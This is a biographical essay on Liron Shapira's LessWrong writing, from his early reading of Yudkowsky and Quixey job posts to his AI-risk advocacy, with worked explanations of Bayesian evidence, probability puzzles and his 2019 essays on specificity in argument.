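# Liron Shapira's LessWrong participation and rationalist writing before Doom Debates

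## Shapira's record on LessWrong, from reader in 2007 to AI-risk campaigner

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur in the San Francisco Bay Area, a founder of the app-search company Quixey and later of the relationship-coaching company Relationship Hero. Since 2024 he has hosted Doom Debates, an online show about whether advanced AI will destroy humanity. He was reading LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, long before starting the show, and has posted there as Liron since 2009.

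LessWrong grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias, which, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, opened in November 2006 with Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main authors. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his old posts as its first content. His linked essays on human reasoning, which readers call the Sequences, later came out as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The people and organisations that formed around the essays and the forum are usually called the rationalist community.

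The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's AI-risk organisation, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the EA Forum, its mission is to develop formal tools that would make general-purpose AI safer. The Berkeley-based Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry.

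### The early years, 2007 to 2009

Shapira started reading Yudkowsky in 2007, when Yudkowsky was publishing an essay a day. He calls the site LessWrong, but the essays were then appearing on Overcoming Bias. In a December 2023 interview (*Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*), he said he thought he was 19 at the time. On another podcast (*Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*), he said he was 20 and guessed that a Reddit link had brought him there about a third of the way through the series. He describes the essays' "payload" as the warning that AI was going to kill everybody, which was why being rational mattered so much.

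Shapira met Yudkowsky in the summer of 2008. In his September 2025 *Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Rationality*, he recalled a small circle of young people in Silicon Valley who talked about a coming war over the galaxy and the grand strategy it would require, while everyone around them went to work on phones and self-driving cars. In 2009, he went to Yudkowsky's house once a week for perhaps eight weeks and worked on his own projects beside him, because somebody had told him that Yudkowsky got more done with company. Yudkowsky was supposed to be writing a book on rationality, and by Shapira's account he unwound from it by writing chapters of his long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

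These are memories told some fifteen years later by an open admirer, and they give two different ages for him in 2007, so the details may be unreliable. They place him close to the source of the AI-risk argument when very few people were paying attention to it. They don't show how much he thought about AI from day to day, and he wrote about something else in those years.

In his 2009 post *You Are a Brain*, Shapira shared the slides for a two-hour talk aimed at teenagers and college students, with every concept taken from Yudkowsky's posts. He had tried the talk on his old youth group, using optical illusions, lemons and miracle fruit, a berry that makes sour things taste sweet. The teenagers enjoyed it, but when he asked them afterwards for the main idea, they answered with something like "your experience is what you make of it", a piece of folk wisdom that wasn't in the slides. Shapira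 wrote that he had failed to make the concepts clear, and that he had since spent a couple more hours reorganising the material.

The readers' objections were mostly about wording. One complained that a slide about feeling aroused by a photograph of an actress assumed a male, heterosexual audience. Shapira answered that the group had been all male and that the text was speaker's notes. Another questioned the title, arguing that anyone who expects people to be copied into computers one day can hardly believe that a person *is* a brain. Commenters more or less agreed that a person is something a brain does, and that the title was catchy and close enough.

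Commenters also asked for a video. In *You Are A Brain*, Shapira (2015) wrote that he had recorded one six years later. The 32-minute version was for the staff of his software company, which held a seminar on Thursday afternoons. A reader's summary of the video covers maps and territories, heuristics, biases and badly posed questions, but does not mention AI.

### Quixey

Shapira's profile on Wellfound, a listing site for people in start-ups, lists him as founder and chief science officer of Quixey from 2009 to 2016. The company was building a search engine that would let users describe what they wanted to do and find apps for it on any platform. For several years, Quixey looked for staff on LessWrong, among other places.

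In October 2010 Shapira posted a set of screening questions for engineers on the forum. A job advertisement followed in September 2011, whose title described Quixey as a "startup applying LW-style rationality". It said the company was two years old and had many ties to the rationalist community, and it sought engineers at Google's level or better to work in Palo Alto.

Two of Quixey's screening puzzles turn up in the comments on that advertisement, and they give some idea of what the company was testing for. In one, a server sends a stream of N integers and then disconnects. The program does not know N in advance, has very little memory, and must return one of the integers so that each has the same chance of being picked. The standard solution is to keep the first integer and then, when the k-th arrives, swap it in with probability 1/k. The chance that the k-th integer is the one still held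 at the end is then

1/k × k/(k+1) × (k+1)/(k+2) × … × (N−1)/N = 1/N,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. A reader announced that this needed only a fixed amount of memory, then came back to correct himself or herself: the program has to count how many integers have gone by, and the counter grows with the logarithm of N.

The other puzzle, which caused more trouble, asked for a function that takes an arrangement of the numbers 1 to n and returns the "next" one, so that repeated calls produce every arrangement. The function had to be stateless, meaning that it keeps no record of earlier calls. A reader wondered whether it was allowed to look at the numbers. If it could only shuffle positions by one fixed rule, the task was impossible, and the reader proved this for n = 3 by writing out all six possible rules. Each rule brings the list back to its start within three steps,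 so none can reach all six arrangements. The reader concluded that a solver would have to "cheat" by inspecting the contents. But the question specifies the numbers 1 to n, so reading them is arguably fair, and a function that does so can step through the lists in dictionary order (123, 132, 213 and so on).

These are good but ordinary interview puzzles, with nothing specific to LessWrong in them. The link to the forum was the people. A former intern vouched for Shapira's insistence on clean code. Another commenter said that working at Quixey had obviously been a good idea in retrospect, and recommended it to any solid engineer who wasn't already doing something unusually valuable. Others were unconvinced. One had searched for a few apps on both Quixey and Google, and found that Google had the right answer in its top five results while Quixey returned nothing relevant. The same reader found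 Quixey's website full of buzzwords and couldn't tell from it how the company meant to beat Google. Another warned applicants that a career there might be fulfilling but would probably be short.

A later advertisement, *Quixey is hiring a writer*, reported that the company had since taken on a LessWrong user called cata. It asked applicants to email "Bayesian evidence" of a good fit, such as their LessWrong profile. In the forum's usage, Bayesian evidence is any observation that is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The advertisement went on to joke that a writing sample would probably "screen off" everything else. This is a term from probability theory: once the employer has read the sample, the profile adds no further information, or in symbols,

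P(good writer | sample, profile) = P(good writer | sample).

One interested reader worried about moving to Palo Alto, a continent away from home, and having the job fall through. The poster told the reader to write in anyway and pointed to an added line inviting contract writers. This small exchange shows that Shapira was using the forum at this stage to fill jobs, and that he spoke its language easily and trusted its members enough to hire them.

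His formal ties to the community's institutions are harder to verify. Wellfound lists him as an adviser to both MIRI and CFAR, without dates, on a profile it marks as unverified. CFAR began in 2012, so his role there can't have started earlier. MIRI's team page names four "spotlighted advisors", and Shapira is not one of them, but that list may not include every adviser. For now, the only evidence for the advisory roles is Shapira's own word. The same is true of his donations to both organisations, which he mentioned in the December 2023 interview while describing himself as someone who gives a few thousand dollars a year to good causes.

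The record for the decade after 2008 contains only a slide deck and its video, a set of puzzles and two job advertisements, none of them about AI. The forum's decline may be part of the reason. Yudkowsky had turned mainly to fiction by about 2013, and by 2015, according to the EA Forum, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak. It recovered only after a relaunch in late 2017. Shapira's first sustained writing there was a series of essays in 2019 on arguing with concrete examples.

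### The turn to AI

By the 2020s the balance of subjects had changed completely. In June 2026 the profile page of Liron listed his 20 latest posts, going back to 29 October 2021. Sorted by subject, they come out like this:

| Year | Posts | On AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 (from 29 October) | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 |
| 2025 | 7 | 6 |
| 2026 (to June) | 3 | 3 |

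Of the two exceptions, one attacks claims about Web3, the proposed blockchain-based internet, and the other, from January 2025, is about probability puzzles. A stricter count would also exclude a debate about whether probabilities of doom mean anything, and perhaps the Yudkowsky interview, since both are partly about how to reason. Excluding both would still leave 16 of 20. His comments cover more topics than his posts and include a good deal of advice on keeping a conversation going on a dating app.

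Most of the recent posts also differ in kind from his earlier ones. Of the 13 since July 2024, 11 are interviews, debates or commentary, and nearly all of those link to a recording or text published elsewhere. All 20 posts together had about 770 points, while his total karma, the running score of other members' votes, stood at 4,884. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that he earned most of his reputation on the forum with comments and earlier posts.

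The first clear sign of outreach in the list is a question from 15 October 2022, *Best resource to go from typical smart tech savvy person*. Shapira asked what such a person could read or watch to become someone who "gets AGI risk urgency". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of things people can.) He wrote that most people in technology saw AI as one more trend, like smartphones or crypto, and thought of any risk to humanity as they would of an asteroid strike. He wanted something that would make the danger feel at least as urgent as climate change, because he thought a significant fraction of the people who came to see the danger that way would do something useful about it.

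He had two candidates, a long explainer from the popular blog Wait But Why and Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". The first was accessible, and the second covered more of the argument. He thought neither was quite right for an ordinary person who saw no sign from the people around them that anything was wrong. If nothing better existed, he might make it himself, perhaps laid out like technical documentation, so that readers could follow it from start to finish or skip around.

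One reader replied that this had been a main purpose of the Sequences. Another passed on advice not to show Yudkowsky's writing to machine-learning researchers, who tend to dislike alarming openings. The longest reply questioned whether an explainer could do the job. The commenter argued that hardly anyone can judge AI risk from first principles, so people look to experts, and the experts who were frightened were mostly those who had chosen AI safety as a career. The commenter asked what an outsider should think if astronomers announced that a black hole would swallow the universe within 50 years and physicists shrugged. The commenter took AI risk seriously because of long-standing trust in the rationalist community, which a newcomer lacks. This is a difficulty for Shapira's project, since he too had been reading Yudkowsky for 15 years by then.

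The date of the question also fits poorly with Shapira's own account of how he became alarmed. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, he said that for years he had accepted the danger but assumed there were decades left to deal with it. He said ChatGPT changed his mind because it seemed to reason flexibly and understand what words mean. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than six weeks after he had asked LessWrong how to convince people that the matter was urgent. His view probably changed gradually, and he remembers the most vivid moment as the cause.

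Shapira formed this belief in or soon after 2007 and began campaigning some 15 years later. The only signs that he acted on it in between are undated donations and advisory roles. He became more active after the question post. In March 2023 he published a rebuttal of Hanson's sceptical position on AI risk. He also helped with the logistics of a San Francisco protest that was part of an eight-country call to pause AI development. In December 2023, six months before Doom Debates began, the podcaster Theo Jaffee introduced him as one of Twitter's most prominent advocates for AI safety.

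Shapira has kept up his ties with the community, and he mentions in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* that he went to LessOnline, a gathering for its writers and readers, in 2026. But he no longer writes mainly for them. When LessWrong readers complained that the 2025 Yudkowsky interview fawned on its guest, and one spoke of a personality cult, Shapira replied that people who felt that way were probably few relative to his target audience. He did complain on Twitter about the interview's score, calling LessWrong "a circular firing squad" because the interview, which promoted Yudkowsky's new book, had earned 83 points of karma while another member's more tentative review of the book had earned 152. A commenter on the forum explained the gap differently, saying that link posts usually score lower and that people who like his show don't need LessWrong to find it.

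## The lessons Shapira took from Yudkowsky's essays

Shapira has gone through the lessons of the Sequences in detail twice, looking back 16 years in a December 2023 interview with Theo Jaffee and 18 years in September 2025, when he interviewed Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had a book to promote in 2025, and Shapira told viewers that the shocking claims about AI were the conclusion of a "very deep worldview", which he wanted to lay out first. His list is therefore partly a guide for newcomers, and he may have picked lessons that lead to those claims. One of them, specificity, became the subject of his own essays in 2019. The rest are about how people come to believe things and why it matters.

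### The evolved brain

Shapira told Jaffee that he already thought of himself as rational when he found LessWrong, because he had worked out that God wasn't real and that science was how people learn things. He recalled on the Bayesian Conspiracy podcast that at 16 he believed he had "already solved philosophy" and had concluded that there was no God, that nihilism was basically correct, and that living was no worse than dying.

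The idea that the brain is an organ like any other unsettled Shapira. Natural selection shaped it for survival and tribal politics, favoring accurate beliefs only so far as they helped with those. Seeking the truth therefore means using the brain for something it didn't evolve to do, like playing the piano with your feet. People can do it, but only with practice. Shapira concluded that rationality was an art with many levels and that he had been on the lowest. He gave Jaffee modest examples of its use. People who think they know something should be willing to bet on it, and an official briefing a president should give a range of probabilities instead of writing that the enemy "may plausibly attack".

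Shapira told Yudkowsky that this lesson runs through all of the essays. Yudkowsky agreed, with a qualification. Selection's one long-run criterion is how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind, including those its relatives carry, but the ancestors who worked out the truth a little sooner were often the ones who survived. People can therefore see what is in front of them, notice when events surprise them, and tell whether one claim follows from another, even while social and political pressures push them elsewhere. "The truth is in there, it's just not alone," he said. The qualification matters because a brain with no feeling for truth could never discover that it was biased, let alone learn to do better.

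Shapira was teaching this lesson in 2009, which is evidence that he had absorbed it by then. He titled his slides *You Are a Brain*, and in 2025 he still called the lesson "I am a brain".

### Philosophy as engineering

The only source for the next lesson is Shapira's own memory. He began reading Yudkowsky just after his third year of college, soon after taking his required philosophy courses, so he met many of the same questions in both. In class, as he remembers it, students wanted good grades, the approved opinions, or something to show off with over a late-night beer. At best they were curious, as he hopes he was, about questions such as whether the Bayesians or the frequentists were right, but nothing depended on the answer. (Frequentists define a probability as how often something happens over many repetitions. Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief, which can apply to a single event.)

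Yudkowsky expected people to build an AI more powerful than all of humanity, and somebody would have to decide what it valued. Shapira told Jaffee that the challenge had struck him as "what code would you like to write, Mr. Rational?"

In *Executable philosophy*, a short reference entry last updated in June 2016, Yudkowsky says that a philosophical analysis must be stated in terms a programmer could use in writing a program, and must produce adequate answers within years or decades rather than centuries. Shapira can't have read this entry in 2007, but it summarizes the attitude he describes.

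An old problem in ethics shows what this attitude demands. People want different things, and some want things that would hurt them, so it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to help them all. Yudkowsky's answer, published in 2004 as coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly that the AI should do what people would want if they knew what it knew, had considered the same arguments, and were more like the people they wished to be. In the 2025 interview he gave the example of a man who asks for a glass of mercury because he thinks it will make him immortal. The AI shouldn't hand it over, because the man wouldn't want it if he were better informed. Other cases are harder, for example if 80% of people would still be "jerks" after such reflection. Yudkowsky said of the basic question, "It's done." Shapira said only that the proposal was progress and that people might disagree about how much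 it had solved. He was right to be careful, because the problem is still unsolved by the standard of *Executable philosophy*: nobody knows how to write a program that works out what a person would want if they knew more.

When Shapira said that philosophy can reduce to AI engineering, Yudkowsky narrowed the claim. He said that developers who push an AI hard towards good prediction and planning don't have to work out a good deal of the philosophy themselves. He asked his listeners to imagine AIs that have inspected their own code, rewritten whatever they disapproved of, and settled on a version they endorse. Nearly all the competent ones would agree that water is H2O and that trees are made of atoms, so humans don't need to settle such questions for them. Humans have to do the philosophy in advance only where competent AIs could settle on different answers and people care which one they get.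 His main example was preferences. One AI might steer the galaxy towards a happy future for all living things and another towards as many tiny molecular spirals as possible, and both would approve of themselves.

This seems to undercut Shapira's own example. He had offered frequentist statistics as a doctrine that one could reject because an AI built on it wouldn't work. But if the doctrine leads to bad predictions, the pressure to predict well should remove it without help from philosophers. Neither man remarked on this. The narrower claim also rests on a disputed premise, that intelligent minds need not converge on values as they do on chemistry. Yudkowsky said that in 2000 he still assumed the opposite, that a very smart machine would automatically turn out very nice.

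Shapira still treats deep questions as ones a working machine might answer. On the Bayesian Conspiracy podcast, he discussed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how words can mean anything beyond the marks on the page. He thinks language models have more or less solved it. They represent a concept such as love by its position along many numerical dimensions (he suggested 30,000), and he suspects the brain does much the same. He ranked this with Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and Darwin's account of where people come from, because each answered a question and showed that it had an answer. He added that he was no expert in linear algebra or neuroscience and was waiting for somebody to correct him. A philosopher might well reply that a machine can use a word correctly without anyone having explained what meaning is.

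### Evidence

Yudkowsky's September 2007 essay *What is Evidence?* begins with the example of an untied shoelace. Sunlight bounces off the lace into the eye, nerves carry a signal to the brain, the brain builds a picture, and the wearer comes to believe the lace is untied. The essay defines evidence as an event connected by cause and effect to whatever one wants to know about. *[SEQ RERUN] What is Evidence?*, a summary for LessWrong members rereading the series together, adds the comparison of likelihoods that the forum calls Bayesian evidence.

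Shapira used this comparison as his definition in 2025, with a dark cloud as the evidence and rain as the hypothesis. In symbols, E is evidence for H when

P(E | H) > P(E | not H).

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. Multiplying the old odds of the belief by this ratio gives the new odds.

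Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and dark clouds appear on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Before anyone looks at the sky, the odds of rain are 3:7. The likelihood ratio for dark clouds is 80/20, or 4, so seeing them raises the odds to 12:7, a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. Counting days gives the same result. Out of 100 days, 24 are rainy and cloudy and 14 are dry and cloudy, so it rains on 24 of the 38 cloudy days. The absence of dark clouds is also evidence. Its ratio is 20/80, which lowers the chance of rain to about 10%. Averaged over all days, the forecasts must equal the original 30%, because anyone who expects to be more confident after looking should already be more confident. If dark clouds were equally common on rainy and dry days, the ratio would be 1 and seeing them wouldn't change the odds.

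Yudkowsky said that people go wrong when they forget to consider the other possibility. For example, the sun appears to go round the earth, but the sky would look the same if the earth were turning and the sun stood still.

Shapira then applied the definition to the argument that AI probably won't end the world because the world has never ended before. He expected to show that the world's survival so far was no evidence at all. Yudkowsky answered that in one sense it was evidence, because if catastrophes arrive at a steady but unknown rate, a long history without one makes a low rate more likely.

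Shapira had met a version of this point two years earlier, when Jaffee suggested to him that eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe might mean that his intuitions about doom ran too high. Shapira replied that a risk of 1% a year leaves a chance of 0.99⁸⁰, or about 44%, of getting through eighty years, so humanity had won something like a coin flip and his estimate could stand. But if the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 92%. Survival is about twice as likely on the lower estimate, so it should roughly double a person's odds in favor of that estimate over the higher one. Shapira was right that the record doesn't refute his 1%, but it does count a little against it.

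The argument about AI depends on whether the danger is part of such a steady background. In 2025 Shapira admitted that the matter was subtler than he had realised, and narrowed his claim. He now argued that if the world is about to end for the first time, its history so far looks exactly like that of a world that will be fine, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Yudkowsky accepted this for a one-time catastrophe unconnected to anything earlier. A sceptic can still argue that AI is connected to earlier dangers, because civilisation has survived other dangerous technologies and may be sturdier than it looks. Yudkowsky declined to discuss the further complication that nobody is left to observe the histories that end badly, saying that people whose important decisions depend on such puzzles have usually made a mistake somewhere.

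### The "Two Boys" puzzles

In January 2025 Shapira posted *Practicing Bayesian Epistemology with “Two Boys” Probability Puzzles* on LessWrong. In the simplest puzzle, a parent with two children says that at least one is a boy and asks for the probability that both are. Listing the children by age leaves three equally likely cases, boy-girl, girl-boy and boy-boy, so the standard answer is 1/3.

Next, the parent says that at least one child is a boy born on a Tuesday. There are 49 combinations of weekdays for two children. If the children are a boy and a girl, the boy was born on a Tuesday in 7 of the 49 combinations for each birth order. If both are boys, at least one was born on a Tuesday in 13 (7 for the elder plus 7 for the younger, minus the one counted twice). The probability that both are boys is therefore 13/(13 + 7 + 7), or 13/27, which is nearly a half.

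Shapira found both problems easy and credited his reading ("LessWrong trained me well"). Then he got stuck, for longer than he wanted to admit, on a version by Isaac King. In it, the parent has at least one boy, "born on a day that I'll tell you in 5 minutes", and the reader must give the probability that both children are boys, first now and then after the parent names the day. If hearing "Tuesday" would raise the probability to 13/27, so would hearing any other day, so one should raise it immediately. But if it stays at 1/3, why did hearing "Tuesday" make a difference in the earlier problem?

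He solves this by asking what makes the parent say "Tuesday". If only one of two boys was born on a Tuesday, the parent could have named either boy's day, and names Tuesday only half the time. So 12 of the 13 boy-boy combinations count for half each, and the total is 1 + 12 × ½ = 7. All three kinds of family now have equal weight, and the probability stays at 1/3.

He then asked the same question about the simplest puzzle. The parents he knows are more likely to pose it when they do have two boys, so that they can smirk and offer a bet. If they are three times as likely to do so, the odds of two boys rise from 1:2 to 3:2. Or perhaps parents with one child of each sex choose at random whether to ask about boys or girls, in which case the probability of two boys is 1/2.

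A commenter objected that King's wording was ambiguous, because the parent might have written down a particular day and then reported that at least one child is a boy born on that day. In that case, the answer is 13/27 from the start. The objection is correct as long as the parent picked the day without regard to the children's birthdays, and it supports Shapira's larger point about asking where a statement comes from.

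His praise of Bayesianism is less convincing. Another commenter imagined meeting a parent of two whose child runs up and turns out to be a boy, which makes the chance of two boys 1/2. Shapira wondered whether a non-Bayesian might still say 1/3. The commenter replied that a frequentist would repeat the experiment and find that the answer is 1/2. Shapira called this sort of flexibility "mental gymnastics", but the commenter had the better argument. Bayesians and frequentists disagree about whether to assign probabilities to things that nobody can repeat, but anyone could check every probability in these puzzles by counting enough families, so the two schools agree about them.

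The puzzle was an old one on the forum. Readers of Yudkowsky's *My Bayesian Enlightenment* had argued over which wording gives the answer 1/3 and what one has to assume about the parent.

### Reasoning and rationalization

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) applies the same question to arguments by asking how each one came to be written. In his example, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp or a shiny surface hint imperfectly at which one. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then lists above it every sign that favours B and leaves out those that favour A.

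Reasons the arguer finds after choosing a conclusion don't make it more reliable. The arguer chose it because of a bid, so it is evidence of who bid more, and it is evidence about the diamond only if the bids were related to the diamond. Yudkowsky compares the arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists and weighs the signs on both boxes before writing down an 85% probability that box B contains the diamond. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

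The essay is mainly about arguing with oneself. A driver who doesn't want to pay to replace squealing brakes can look for reasons why the car is fine. Whatever reasons turn up, the driver decided by the rule "Never repair anything expensive", and the driver's safety depends on how good that rule is.

Shapira told Yudkowsky that this left him reeling for a few days. He compared it to a video game camera pulling back to show that the world is a flat island made of polygons. A written argument had seemed to him to have authority of its own, but now it was useful only as evidence of the reasoning that produced it. He says he applies the idea when founders rehearse with him for an interview at Y Combinator, the start-up investor. When they ask what to say to convince the interviewers, he asks what would convince the founders themselves that the company is a good idea.

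In the 2025 interview, Shapira described a hypothetical writer who puts "we're all going to be fine" at the bottom of a page and lists 20 reasons above it. He asked whether a reader should treat the page as reasoning, evidently expecting a no. "Yes, you should," said Yudkowsky. He explained that the reader can't know which part came first, and that a society whose members dismiss arguments by guessing at motives will make little progress in its public debates. Shapira agreed at once that the reader has to engage with the page and find out why it is weak. Yudkowsky added that once readers find important arguments missing, they can stop assuming that whatever the writer left out doesn't exist.

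Yudkowsky gives the same warning in the original essay. He ends *The Bottom Line* by calling it a caution for one's own thinking, and remarks that when the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. Shapira needed reminding of this, which suggests that he had remembered the exciting half of the essay better than the caution. He does sometimes address the argument itself, though. He told Jaffee that people who promoted uses for blockchains beyond cryptocurrency were "just rationalizing", but he also had a reason that didn't depend on their motives. If a thief stole the digital token that proved he owned his house, he would call the police and go on living there, so the blockchain would have protected nothing.

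A LessWrong reader later used the essay against Yudkowsky, writing that he had caught "bottom line syndrome" by making up his mind about AI 20 years earlier. By Yudkowsky's own rule, that accusation doesn't answer his arguments. But the reader also made a claim that does need an answer, that present AIs had proved far easier to align than anyone expected in the 2000s.

### Something to protect

In *Something to Protect* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what would make anyone work this hard at thinking. Western superheroes, he writes, get their powers by accident and then look for a use for them, while in much Japanese fiction the power comes from having someone to protect. He thinks rationality works the same way. His example is a choice between saving 400 people for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. Many people prefer the certainty. But if a parent's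 daughter is one of the 500, and nobody knows which one, her chance of living is 80% under the first plan and 90% under the second. A parent who cares more about her than about feeling principled will do the multiplication and choose the second plan.

Shapira used the idea to explain why the investor Charlie Munger and the physicist Richard Feynman had never needed LessWrong. Munger wanted to look after his portfolio and Feynman wanted to advance physics, so both cared more about results than about how they looked. This is a much milder claim than Yudkowsky's, which is that nobody masters the art of rationality until more than their own life is at stake. Feynman is also an odd choice, because Yudkowsky's essay uses Feynman's name for the stage Yudkowsky himself had reached before he had anything to protect, when he merely believed that he ought to be rational.

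Shapira's own story also follows the Western order. He told Jaffee that he started with rationality, enjoyed it, felt he was made for it, and later found out there was something he was supposed to use it for.

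## Specificity: the method of argument in the 2019 essays

The one LessWrong lesson that Shapira wrote up at length is the habit of asking "What's an example of that?" He calls it specificity, and he began the Specificity Sequence, a series of posts about it, on 2 September 2019. He said in *Liron Shapira on Specificity and AI Doom*, an episode of the Stoic philosophy podcast Stoa Conversations, that he had learned the habit from the forum and felt that nobody had written it up properly.

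### Where the habit came from

Yudkowsky had already written about specificity in 2012. His post *Be Specific* opens at an event where Paul Graham and Harj Taggar of Y Combinator questioned founders on stage. They asked one pair what their dating software did better than a friend's introduction, and the pair answered that it provided "the better connections for people". Yudkowsky, in the audience, started whispering "Be specific!" because the answer also described Facebook, or Western Union in the days of telegrams.

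The post suggests a criterion for "specific enough", borrowed from logic. There are two ways to verify that every positive whole number below 5, multiplied by 7, gives less than 50. One can deduce it from a general rule (anything below 5, times 7, is below 35), or one can list the products 7, 14, 21 and 28 and check each one, which logicians call model-checking. Yudkowsky guesses that a description is specific enough when the listener can check the disputed point against it in the second way. Graham wanted founders to describe a customer using their product, so that he could judge for himself whether it was better instead of being told that it was.

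CFAR was then looking for ways to teach skills such as specificity, and offered $50 for each suggested exercise it tested and $500 for each it adopted. Its own exercise, in which people named examples of a category, hadn't worked. People at its early camps had still picked up the habit of being specific, because the instructors kept asking them to be more specific. Shapira writes in *Specificity*, the introduction to his series, that he had a similar experience at a CFAR workshop. Yudkowsky also once asked him a question about his start-up that he couldn't answer well.

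One reader responded to the offer with the Monday-Tuesday game. The player imagines that a belief is true on Monday and false on Tuesday, then tells the story of each day, beginning with "I wake up". If the two stories are the same, the belief makes no difference to what the player expects to see. The game requires a little more than Shapira's usual question, because an example of a belief only describes Monday.

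### The Acme dialogue

In *The Power to Demolish Bad Arguments*, Shapira teaches the method by telling the same conversation three times. In it, a friend, "Steve", says a company called Acme exploits its workers by paying them too little.

In the first version, Shapira immediately answers that jobs are good at any wage, because more demand for labour pushes wages up. He thinks this might pass for intelligent conversation, but he has replied before finding out what Steve means, so they can't discover where they disagree. Double Crux, a CFAR technique, aims to help two people discover this by looking for the underlying belief that would change both their minds.

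In the second version, Shapira asks what "exploits" means, and Steve gives a dictionary definition, "to use selfishly for one's own ends". Shapira objects that every company tries to make money for its shareholders, and Steve replies that Acme is ruining capitalism. They have swapped one abstract word for another and could keep doing so, which Shapira compares to throwing balls around in a ball pit.

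In the third, he asks Steve to describe one worker Acme exploits. Steve may make the worker up, since the only purpose is to find out what the claim would look like if it were true. Steve describes a single father who earns roughly the minimum wage, has no paid vacation, hardly sees his children and couldn't afford to repair his car. Shapira asks what this man would be doing if Acme didn't exist. After some prodding, Steve says he'd be a cashier at McDonald's, with three weeks' paid vacation.

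But the man could take that job now, perhaps with less competition, since Acme has hired some of the other applicants. Steve says Acme's advertisements tricked him by playing up the flexible hours. They settle on $13 an hour for both jobs, with flexible hours at Acme and paid vacation at the other. Steve then also complains that Acme preys on people who need cash quickly and plans to automate their jobs. Shapira returns to the father's story, puts the difference at about 5% of the man's pay (three weeks out of 52 is nearly 6%) and suggests that flexible hours could easily be worth that much to him. Steve half agrees but says this is just one story. When Shapira invites him to start again with a better one, he gives up and says he just thinks Acme is greedy.

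Steve makes a clear claim, that misleading advertisements lead workers to accept a worse deal than they realise, and Shapira answers it by arguing that the loss is small. So Shapira isn't quite right to conclude that he never tried to refute Steve because he never found out what the claim was. One reader wrote that Steve had been specific enough as soon as he named McDonald's. Another supplied the coherent example that Steve needed but failed to think of. In the first version of the post the company was Uber, and without Uber the driver might have had a better-paid job driving a taxi. If Uber has driven out the taxi firms, the driver can't simply take that job instead.

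The question doesn't always make the claim collapse. If Steve complains that Oregon's coastline is too straight, Shapira would ask whether he is happy with it as long as it includes Coos Bay. Nobody can predict his answer, so nobody yet knows what he is complaining about.

### The ladder of abstraction

The second part of the series, *How Specificity Works*, explains the method with the ladder of abstraction, an image Yudkowsky had taken from the writer S. I. Hayakawa. Someone who explains "red" by calling it a colour, and a colour a quality, is climbing the ladder, while someone who points to a fire engine is going down it. When Steve says that information should be free, Shapira goes straight to the bottom and asks why he shouldn't have had to pay $6.99 for his copy of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, of which $1.15 went to Harper Lee's estate. After discussing a few such cases, including authors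 who might live on advertising, they can go back up and make a general claim with a definite meaning.

Shapira thinks people prefer the top of the ladder because going up only requires leaving out details, while going down requires choosing them from many possibilities. Any choice may be wrong or reveal something the speaker would rather keep quiet. An abstract phrase like "digital libertarianism" also sounds cleverer than a concrete example like buying a paperback.

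Yudkowsky had pointed out that the ladder is really a lattice, in which each concept has many others above and below it. Suppose days differ in weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), temperature (hot or cool) and whether they fall on a weekend. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of day. A concept is any set of these kinds, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible concepts. "Sunny" covers four kinds of day, "sunny and cool" covers two, and the concept at the bottom covers none.

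Shapira later coined the term "hollow abstraction" for a pitch that sounds meaningful but is like that last concept. If S(C) is the set of concrete situations in which a claim C would be true, his question tests whether

S(C) ≠ ∅.

One example is enough to show that a claim isn't hollow, but a speaker's failure to give one is only evidence that it is. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people with good claims can't think of an example. A reader of the introduction said this happened to them a lot. Shapira replied that he usually found it annoying to think of examples, but not strangely difficult unless something was wrong with the claim.

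The remaining posts apply the habit to different fields. The post on start-ups appeared on 4 September, followed that month by a companion piece called "Examples of Examples" and posts on scientific breakthroughs, climate change, the word "God", emotional maturity, teaching and mental models. One on drawing appeared in November. With the first three, that makes 12 posts, which fits Shapira's recollection on Stoa Conversations that he wrote about a dozen. The first three posts and those on start-ups and teaching each had around 90 to 100 points, and the one on "God" had 21.

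The post on emotional maturity applies the question to the author's own feelings. Its example is an employee of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, who felt that its users were being cruel to her. She went through their comments one by one and found each of them reasonable. Their number had upset her. This is a good use of the method, but it also shows a limit, since being criticised by a crowd is a real experience that no single comment can illustrate.

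### Objections from readers

Many of the first readers disliked the tone. The original post mocked Steve for "sloshing around his mental ball pit", and they already had political opinions about Uber. One commenter thought Shapira had chosen his conclusion first and then picked Steve's arguments apart to win. The commenter added that refuting a bad argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

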